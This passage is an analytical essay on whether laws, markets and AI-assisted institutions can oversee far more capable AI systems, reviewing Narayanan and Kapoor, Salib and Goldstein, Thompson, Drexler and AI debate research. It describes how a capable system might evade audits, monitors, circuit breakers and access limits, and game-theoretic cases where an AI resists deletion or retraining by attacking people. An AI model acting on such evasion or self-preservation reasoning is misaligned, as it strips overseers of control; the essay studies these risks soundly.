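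Narayanan and Kapoor criticize discussions of control for dwelling on two extremes: aligning a model and then leaving safety decisions to it, or having a person approve every action. Approving every action removes most of the benefit of automation, and the approver either stops scrutinizing the actions or loses out to a rival with a less safe system. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods from engineering and computer security that fall between these extremes. The last column of the table below gives ways a pessimist might say each method could be circumvented.

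| Control | How it works | How a far more capable system might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Assessors test the system before release and at intervals afterwards | It recognises the tests and behaves well during them |
| Monitoring | Operators watch the system at work and step in when it departs from expected behaviour | It keeps harmful acts within the expected pattern |
| Fail-safes | The system falls back to a safe state when it malfunctions | It does harm without malfunctioning |
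| Circuit breakers | Operations stop automatically when they pass a set threshold | It stays below the threshold |
| Least privilege | The system gets only the access that its task requires | It finds a flaw in the software that limits access, or persuades somebody to widen it |
| Reversibility | Designers make sure that people can undo what the system does | It finds an action that nobody can undo |

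They add redundancy in critical parts, mathematical proofs that code meets its specification, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

The lower rows of the table are more promising when the capability gap is wide. Auditors and monitors have to judge what the system is doing, and Rost argued that such judgment fails everywhere at once when the gap is large. Least privilege requires much less judgment. An administrator can withhold a password without understanding what the system would have done with it, though she does need software without security holes and colleagues who won't share their own passwords.

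Narayanan and Kapoor would also put many defences outside the AI system. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), so they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They think the same measures would protect against a system with bad goals of its own, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. In their example, a robot that interpreted "get paperclips as quickly as possible" literally might try to steal them, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

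Probation can screen out a foolish system, but one that understood it was on probation would follow the rules while it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Their confidence depends on a forecast that these techniques will improve at least as fast as the deception, which the history of electricity cannot settle.

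Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a study of their own. This is a large omission, because an army is the clearest case of an institution that exists to exercise power, and rivalry between states gives commanders a strong reason to hand more of that power to capable machines. They themselves note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their argument that ordinary institutions suffice therefore covers only civilian AI.

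### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions based on the claim about error floors. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They mean this to apply particularly to teams, especially those with simple automated tools. The second is that the same holds for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Neither prediction has a deadline, and they admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Persuasion matters more for oversight, because a board can't check a system that can talk it into anything, but forecasts are easier to score.

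The forecasting platform Metaculus has come closest to a fair test. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025, just after the essay appeared, the bots scored −20.03. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

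The professionals' clear lead disappeared within about a year, but the bots have not overtaken them. The comparison also fits the wording of the prediction only loosely, because the questions range from elections to car deliveries and sport, and the human "team" is a pooled set of forecasts (usually the median) rather than a group of people arguing with one another.

A more widely noticed result came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs finished second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the Cup tests the prediction less directly than the team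 tournaments do. Metaculus (2026) invites "forecasters new and experienced" to take part, so the best human forecasters may not have entered, and entrants competed individually, on questions that included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, likens such successes to exhibition results.

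A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment, a company that uses superforecasters in its work for clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline came from individuals working largely alone, although research shows that teams do better, and that few of the questions resembled the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about. It also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which has since almost disappeared. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its first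 two points bear directly on what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The same benchmark offers a hint about the error floor. It had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of them, including the best AI system and the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown. That could be because prices were already close to the limit of what anybody can know, or because many entrants mostly copied the prices. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

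None of these results refutes the prediction. No AI system has clearly beaten a trained team that deliberates over geopolitical questions, but none of these competitions tested that. Still, the prediction has much less support than it had in 2025, when the professionals were well ahead. A floor on forecasting error would explain why the bots caught up and then stopped, but we would also see two close seasons if the bots were in the process of overtaking the professionals. If they pull clearly ahead in the next few tournaments, the floor is lower than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

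Accuracy on single questions may not be the most important measure. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A party to a dispute that can afford thousands of forecasts has an advantage even if each is no better than a human's, although its overseers can buy them too. But steering events requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow from each available move. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute's tests found AI systems significantly worse at these, and the experts interviewed in that article still rated them below top superforecasters. The evidence for superhuman foresight is therefore weakest for conditional forecasts, the kind a takeover would most need.

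### Why firms might hand over power anyway

The main objection to the view that capability is not power is that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without breaking in anywhere or tricking anyone, because their owners profit from giving it to them. A firm that lets a system read its email, run its servers and pay its suppliers gets more done than a cautious rival, and the rival then has to follow. If every gain in capability makes it worthwhile to grant more access, more capable systems will end up with more power. People's growing reliance on AI labour also makes that access harder to withdraw.

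Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", but they expect market forces to restrain it, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety partly explains these outcomes.

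Narayanan and Kapoor would use regulation where the market fails. Companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and aviation all cut corners on safety when other people suffered the harm. Regulators can hold companies responsible through liability, inspections and standards, and once they do, companies stop racing to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this doesn't always happen, and discuss social media as a case where regulators were slow and market pressure was not enough, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm.

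Their own contrast between cars and social media shows where the reply is weak. Customers and regulators punish failures they can see and trace to a company, such as a crash. They have no reason to punish a system that does excellent work for years while concealing a fault, and a firm would give such a system more access than an error-prone one. A system can therefore be badly controlled without being error-prone. Markets are good at removing errors, and in doing so they may encourage firms to tolerate poor control.

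Regulation also tends to follow disasters. New York rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911, and the new laws came soon enough to protect later workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to recover from AI accidents in the same way, while the pessimists think one such accident might be irreversible.

They concede that a company could become so large that its failure would bring down civilisation, but they see this as a problem of concentrated power. They favour resilience, meaning a society that can absorb shocks, and would spread AI widely, including through open-source models, so that no one controls too much of it. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few actors, because it would concentrate power further. They think a compromise between the two is unlikely to work, because the measures that might contain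 a superintelligence make ordinary abuses of power worse, while spreading AI widely could release a superintelligence that nobody can recall.

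## The view that law can hold if the agent gains from it

A rule can bind a party strong enough to break it, as long as that party does better by keeping it. In Weingast's model, a ruler respects his citizens' property once he expects them to unite against him if he doesn't. Proponents of this view focus less on what an AI system wants than on what it would lose by breaking the law. They think the prospect of that loss could restrain a system whose goals nobody intended, and perhaps even one far stronger than its overseers.

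The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that, in the long run, it matters most that people and robots share a mutually acceptable law to keep the peace and deal with each other, and less that they agree on the "right" values. In a blog passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. Hanson thought that if the robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, our "retirement income" could buy us a comfortable place in a world we no longer ran.

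One reader replied that engineers who could make robots value obedience could give them other good values too. This is a fair objection if the robots obey because of how engineers built them, since obedience would then be a kind of alignment. Hanson's view is an alternative to alignment only if robots would keep the law because they gain from doing so. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, someone he had partly persuaded complained that he hadn't offered much explanation of why law would protect us from robots far more powerful than we are. Two later attempts to explain this use game theory.

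### Why people and AI systems might attack each other

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how law affects the risk of a catastrophic conflict between people and AI systems. They consider systems that are at least partly misaligned, can reason strategically and have what the paper calls moderate power, meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

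Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a company's system shares 40 per cent of its goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company will want to delete or retrain the first system, and the police and courts would side with the company. The system can't pursue its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to act first against the company and anybody who might help it. The company gets the benefits of the replacement but bears only part of the risk of retaliation, which everyone shares.

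Salib and Goldstein model the situation with illustrative payoffs. An "attack" by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an "attack" by the AI means permanently disempowering or destroying humanity.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

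If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. So the AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other orders are possible. If an unprovoked attack brought the AI only 2,500, for example because humans start with most of the resources, the AI would prefer peace whenever it expected humans to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so their article is better evidence about possible remedies than about how likely conflict is.

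An AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose, so the obvious legal response, threatening it with punishment, is unlikely to deter it. Similarly, a person facing execution for one crime has little reason to avoid a second.

A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed seems more promising. Suppose it forces humans who exploit an obedient AI to treat it better, which transfers 1,500 from them to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, while humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The arrangement is stable, but only narrowly. If exploiting an obedient AI were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 3,000, so no transfer would satisfy both sides.

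The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Everything such a right gives the AI comes from humans, so humans give up more by honouring it as AI labour becomes more valuable. A company might keep the old model on file, as the law required, but give nearly all its computers to the successor.

### What a right to trade would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computer time to spend on its own goals. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side was due to act second could keep what it had received and give nothing back. With an enforceable contract, the injured party can go to court, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement.

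People and AI systems could not simply sign a contract never to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, and the gains from these accumulate. In the model, each completed exchange creates new wealth, giving each side a gain of 3. A surprise attack could bring one side 5,000 but would end trade for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

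These totals ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a year, hardly anybody is that patient. With a thousand a year, a party can meet this threshold while valuing next year's gains at just 55 per cent of this year's. The argument therefore depends on frequent trade, which is plausible if AI systems deal with millions of people.

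Even when trade is worth more than conquest, the parties might fight, because each side is better off attacking if it expects the other to attack. If continued trade is worth 10,000, a party should trade if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 5,001, it needs to be 99.9 per cent sure. So trade has to be worth much more than conquest to survive much suspicion.

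Some scholars of international relations think that states obey law only when it suits them, and the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that close-knit neighbours settle disputes with hardly any help from it. Either view suggests that laws would not affect whether people and AI systems traded or fought. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges, police and company managers do follow the law, and that an economy full of strangers needs formal rules. They add that even if law could not change the payoffs, each side could use it to show the other what it intended. Granting AI systems rights while they are still weak enough to exploit would require people to give something up, so it would be more convincing than a promise.

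Proponents of this view also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these were groups of people with similar abilities, so the findings are weak evidence about a trading partner that might eventually do all the work itself.

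### How strong the AI could become

Even the side that expects to win a conflict loses something by fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of taking the remaining 80 per cent. Each can expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

If we raise the AI's chance of winning to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 from war and humans can expect 8. Both still prefer some peaceful splits to war, because peace saves the 20 that war would destroy. But the AI won't accept less than 72, so humans get between 8 and 28. Greater AI strength worsens the terms for humans, but both sides still have an incentive to keep the peace. That incentive disappears when the AI is certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting.

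Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach that point, and that people could move the point further away. An off switch that only sometimes worked would make an attack riskier for the AI. So would a device that crippled advanced chip production after a takeover, because losing that production would probably hurt AI systems more than people. Neither measure would require humans to match the AI's abilities.

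The rights might help an AI reach that point, since it could use its earnings to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to them. These would forbid AI systems to improve their own capabilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. AI systems would also have no general right to copy themselves or keep their activities private. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines and bans from trading could deter it. Courts would base the penalty on how much closer a violation brought the AI to becoming ungovernable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anybody.

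The argument depends heavily on these duties, because in the model the two sides cooperate only if nobody knows when trade will end. Suppose both sides could see that in ten years the AI would no longer need people or fear them. In the last year it would do better to attack, so humans would do better to attack the year before, and by the same reasoning neither side would cooperate even now. The duties have to keep both sides from foreseeing such a date, and overseers can enforce them only if they can tell when an AI is secretly getting stronger. If an AI has already become powerful enough, Salib and Goldstein think "[w]e are dead either way," whether or not it has rights.

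### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about systems that nobody can punish. He imagines a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens the human position in stages.

At first, a government can still punish theft. Suppose the AI gets 10 from an unpunished theft, 6 from trade and −4 from a punished theft. (These numbers are invented, but they follow Thompson's ordering.) People lose 5 if they let the theft stand but only 3 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI, so they will punish it. The AI foresees this and trades, because 6 is better than −4. If people would lose 8 by punishing the AI, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal and get 10.

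Making the penalty harsher would not help in the second case. The AI could face a loss of 400 instead of 4 and still steal, because it knows that nobody will impose the penalty. Even when people lose only 3 by punishing the AI, it could take zinc in amounts small enough that they lose only 2 from each theft. A government that expected many thefts might punish one at a loss to discourage the next, as real courts do, but this game has only one round. Reducing what overseers lose by enforcing a penalty can therefore matter more than making the penalty harsher.

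Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that people can take some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. Each AI then has a reason to take only part of what people make, because people will leave if it takes everything. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if the rivals don't collude and the local AI can't stop people from leaving. Human rulers have sometimes closed their borders to stop emigration, as East Germany did in 1961, and an AI that can take whatever it likes could presumably do the same.

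In the third case people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure monopoly on taking has a lasting stake in what his subjects produce. Suppose people produce 100 each period as long as the AI takes only 40, but produce nothing ever again if it takes everything once. How the AI values the future depends on its discount factor *d*, the value it places now on one unit in the next period. Taking 40 every period is worth

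40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + … = 40/(1 − *d*),

which is more than 100 if *d* is greater than 0.6. A patient AI taxes people, and an impatient one robs them. If people went on producing a little after the robbery, so that the AI could take 20 in every later period, it would have to be more patient before it preferred taxation, with a discount factor of at least 0.75.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience would also depend on how secure its position is. If it thought a newer system had a 40 per cent chance of displacing it each period, its effective discount factor could not exceed 0.6, however long it might otherwise live.

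A ruler's lasting stake also fails to protect people if those who seize their property don't share it. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants from Jewish families and used that wealth to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, and the country lost much of its commercial class, but the king and nobility could do little to stop an institution that kept what it seized. A superintelligence made up of many copies with separate budgets could have the same problem.

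The last case is a powerful AI that has only one chance to take anything. Thompson adapts a model by the economist Peter Leeson of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can make themselves less worth robbing by producing only enough to live on. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and people then produce what they owe. If trade is worth 6 to the AI when the goods arrive, and it could get 3 immediately by spending its effort elsewhere, it will pay as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least one half. Otherwise it ignores people, and they keep producing only enough to live on.

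This protection depends on people being able to refuse to work. An AI that could watch every workshop and punish idleness would not need to pay anyone. Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the monopolist's lasting stake, in which a rational slave-owner would feed, educate and heal its workers whenever this raised their output. He regards this as a protection against gratuitous cruelty. It also shows how little people might have in some of the outcomes he considers successful, because he counts anything short of full confiscation as avoiding catastrophe.

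Thompson says that human welfare gets worse at each step. It clearly does between the first case and the next two, since people go from selling their zinc to losing part of it for nothing. The final step doesn't quite fit, though people's bargaining position may be weaker. When the AI pays in advance, they receive the same top payoff as under an effective government, and even subsistence ranks above being robbed in that game.

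Only his first case contains an institutional check. In the other three, no court or inspector restrains the AI. It takes less because taking more would leave it poorer. Such incentives could work for a wide range of goals, so the pessimists are wrong to think that only good goals could keep people safe once checks fail. But calling the result the rule of law would be misleading.

### A legal order that leaves people out

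Hanson's retirees are safe only if the robots apply the same law to everyone. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they wouldn't. Two AI systems could agree to respect each other's possessions and divide humans' possessions between them. They think an AI would be no more likely to fear theft by a partner that robbed humans than a person is to think a farmer is a thief because he collects eggs from his hens.

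They also think AI systems would have ways of trusting each other that people lack. Two systems might inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or jointly build another system to represent them both. Humans could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one, so they could not join in. Nor are Yudkowsky and Soares sure that there would be several AI systems of similar strength in the first place. One might dominate the rest, or several might merge, and then there would be no common law for people to share. (Their example of the city of mice makes the related point that the law can't protect owners who are unable to defend it.)

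Weingast's model suggests a possible reply. Group A helps group B because A might be the ruler's next victim, and an AI that expected newer systems to surpass it would have a similar reason to oppose a rule that let the strong take from the weak. It might also own shares in companies that people partly own, or hold loans secured on human property, so that cancelling human titles would put its own claims in doubt. But the AI systems could protect themselves more easily by agreeing that only machines have rights. A coalition needs a clear line, and all of them could easily recognise the one between people and machines. The reply is strongest early on, while the systems still need human courts and customers, and weaker once they can verify one another's promises without those courts.

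### Comparative advantage and its limits

The more familiar reply is that AI systems would include people in their legal order because people would be worth trading with. This reply relies on comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with an example. Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty is an accountant who would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. Betty charges $300, so Alice hires her, even though Alice is better at the job.

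Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited. AI systems can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, because running repair robots would take computing away from the search for primes. People can live without chips but not without energy, and an AI short of energy would rather do the repairs itself, using less energy than people would. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

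They argue that greater ability might help people, since a very capable AI could build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. It might, but it could also build more chip factories. If it can turn energy, land and minerals into as many chips as it likes, the chip shortage lasts only until the factories are built, and the AI then competes with people for the things they need to live.

Comparative advantage also doesn't determine whether people could live on what they earned. If a machine can do a day's repairs for a dollar, including everything the AI gives up by using it, nobody will pay a person more than a dollar to do them. The person may still have a comparative advantage at repairs, and both sides may gain from the trade, but food and shelter might cost five dollars a day. If the repairs would instead tie up chips that could otherwise earn $1,000, the AI would pay a person up to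 about that much. Whether people could live on the wage therefore depends on how scarce the resources are that the AI would need to do the work itself.

Once the wage can fall this low, the AI has to compare employing people with taking their land, energy and matter for its own use. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that the AI would gain by taking people's property if its value, minus the cost of the theft, was greater than that of anything they might produce with it. Thompson's AI never makes this comparison. It can buy from people, tax them, rob them or ignore them, but it can't replace them, and he assumes that their output remains valuable because the AI has better uses for its own time.

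In the example of the lasting stake, patience protected people from an AI that wanted to rob them, but if the AI can also replace them, patience makes it more willing to do so. Suppose the AI collects 40 each period by taxing people, but its own machines could make 70 from the same land after a single payment of 90 to build them and remove the inhabitants. The extra 30 per period is worth 30/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. If *d* is 0.9, this is 300, far more than the cost of 90.

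Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them through pollution or some other side effect. He suggests that people could pay the AI to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to do so. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted, and he has just assumed that it needs nothing from them.

Hanson's retirees could own land and shares in a vastly richer economy and live very well without working, provided that the AI systems respected their ownership. This avoids the problem of low wages, but it removes the reason Salib and Goldstein gave for respecting human rights, which was that trade with people would remain worth more than their property. AI systems can also buy resources from people, but this gives them a reason for peace only until the resources have changed hands. After that, the retirees' income would depend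 on whether the AI systems still had something to lose by taking it.

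## The view that institutions can keep pace by using AI themselves

The legal duties that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems can work only if somebody can tell when a system is secretly getting stronger. People may not be able to do this unaided, so supporters of the fourth view would have other AI systems do it. They accept that a board of a dozen people cannot match a superintelligence, but they see no reason why the board should work alone. In their view, the AI systems have to be comparably strong, and people only need to be able to judge the contest between them. Judges with no training in chemistry already decide patent disputes between drug companies, because each company pays chemists to find the flaws in the other's case.

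An AI-assisted institution is an oversight body that uses AI systems to inspect, argue, monitor or respond. Supporters of this approach have to explain how people could judge a contest they can't fully follow, and why they should trust the AI systems on their side.

### Services, markets and branches of government

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that developers could provide superintelligent abilities through many separate services rather than a single agent with plans of its own. Each service would have a limited task, such as translating, designing machines or testing software. Engineers already seek several competing designs, send them out for independent review and hire "red teams" to attack them. Drexler thinks these practices would still work if superintelligent systems did the designing, reviewing and attacking.

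Drexler would put a difficult question to several systems and have others criticise their answers, while assuming that any of them might be trying to deceive people. The deceivers would then have to coordinate. He would make this difficult by using many systems with different training and different information, giving them no memory of earlier tasks, and arranging the work so that a single honest critic could expose a false answer. He concludes that developers can readily avoid collusion, though nobody had tested so strong a claim when he wrote. He also admits that people could use the same services to build the self-directed agents he wants to avoid, and thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

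In a related proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that individually fall short of it. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, together producing a financial report that none could have written alone. Checking each agent separately could miss what the network can do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying individual agents and assuring the safety of the whole system.

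Tomašev and colleagues would have such agents trade with one another in a market connected to the outside world only through monitored channels. They propose four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. AI judges would decide whether work met the terms of a contract, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped.

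Tomašev and colleagues would keep circuit breakers' thresholds secret and change them to stop agents from staying just below them, much as financial auditors don't announce which accounts they will examine. This helps against an agent that can't work out the thresholds by trial and error, but a far more capable agent might work them out. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a highly capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. Many of the measures they describe don't exist yet, and they present the framework as a research agenda.

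Rose Hadshar of Forethought is more concerned with who has access to AI. She proposes giving legislatures, courts and journalists the best systems so that the executive is not the only branch with a large AI workforce. But access to the same model may not be enough. She told Qureshi to think of AI systems as workers, so that one organisation could grow to 10 or 100 times its size while another stayed the same. A parliamentary committee with a hundredth of the executive's computing power would have AI workers of the same quality but far fewer of them. Hadshar therefore also favours distributing computing power more widely. Internationally, she prefers a body that contracts with several competing developers to one that merges them into a single project, which would also leave overseers with more than one supplier of AI systems for checking.

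### Rival experts

Economists have studied when a decision-maker who knows less than her advisers can still learn the truth from them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. These parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it without being caught.

Overseers can sometimes learn what they need from a single interested party. Suppose a company knows how many serious incidents its system has had, from none to ten, and can either open its records to the safety board or keep them closed. A company with no incidents will open them. The board can then infer that any company with closed records has had at least one, so a company with exactly one will open its records too, to avoid being suspected of more. The same reasoning applies to two incidents, then three, until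 only a company with ten has nothing to gain from disclosure. But this works only if the board knows that the records exist and understands what the company wants. If board members have never heard of a test, they won't be suspicious when nobody mentions it.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally solve this problem for a naive or badly informed decision-maker, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the company shows the board seven good test results, and a rival that wants to stop the release shows it the three bad ones, even members who believe only what they see will have all ten.

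This result is encouraging because the members don't need to be as clever as either party. But they do need a rival that has the bad results and wants to reveal them. Two developers whose systems share a flaw might both keep quiet about it, even if they compete fiercely for customers. The members also need to be able to verify the evidence. They can check a hospital's record of deaths, but perhaps not a million pages of analysis by a superintelligence, even if it is all true.

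### Checking a claim without being able to see the answer

Computer scientists have found that a weak verifier can sometimes check the claims of a far stronger prover without trusting it. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls that are identical except possibly in colour. She can't tell them apart, but a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She shows him one ball in each hand, puts both behind her back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, he has to guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

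She can therefore become almost certain of something she can't see. Greater intelligence wouldn't help a cheat guess the result of a fair coin toss, but it might help him find out what she did by noticing a scratch on one of the balls, seeing her hands in a mirror or reading her face, for example. A very capable AI system would be good at finding such leaks. The verifier has to prevent them, but this is a much narrower task than understanding everything the prover knows.

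In 1990, Adi Shamir proved a theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, that shows how far this approach can go. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a verifier with limited computing time can settle by tossing coins and questioning an untrusted prover, with only a tiny chance of error. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer with limited memory could answer, even if it needed an astronomically long time. "Limited" here means that the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Shamir proved that the two sets are the same. For example, PSPACE includes the question of whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. On a very large board, the verifier could never examine all the possible games, but she could still check the prover's answer.

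The verifier turns the claim into a statement about an enormous sum, and the prover gives her a short formula for part of it. These formulas are polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree 10, for example, can agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier picks one of a million points at random, the chance that a false formula matches the true one there is at most 10 in a million. If they don't match, the prover has to defend a new false claim about a smaller sum. They repeat this until the sum is small enough for the verifier to calculate herself.

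The theorem applies to questions with an exact mathematical statement, and most questions that a safety board faces don't have one. Nobody knows how to write one for "this system is safe to release", which depends on how people will use the system and on what counts as harm. Some parts of the board's work come closer. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent's decisions recorded in a ledger where each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so an overseer could detect tampering without understanding the decisions. The board could also test a claimed ability much as the colour-blind woman did. If a company said that its system could identify contaminated blood samples, the board could send it contaminated and clean samples under code numbers. This would show what the system can do, but not what it will do after release.

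### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to extend this kind of checking to questions that need human judgment. Two AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge, and developers use the judge's verdict to train them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a change to a large computer program that no one has time to review in full. One system writes the code, and a second, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic says that a function gives the wrong result, and the first system defends it by going through the calculation step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on an existing code library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company is running a different version. The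 judge can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Debate saves the judge work because she follows only one branch of the argument. Suppose a safety case depends on a million steps, and in each round its defender divides the disputed claim into ten parts and the critic chooses which part to dispute. They can reach a single step in six rounds, because 10⁶ is a million. Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised model, a judge with limited computing power can use such debates to answer much harder questions than she could alone.

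Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find a flaw if there was one. Real debaters might know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each contains no factor. A quick mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one assertion is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known practical way to find them for the hardest numbers of this size. If only one range contains a factor and the opponent picks a range to challenge at random, the dishonest debater will win 999 times out of 1,000.

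In this example, the critic could win by showing the judge the test. In a dispute about a safety case, the critic might have nothing like that to show, only good reason to think there was a flaw somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

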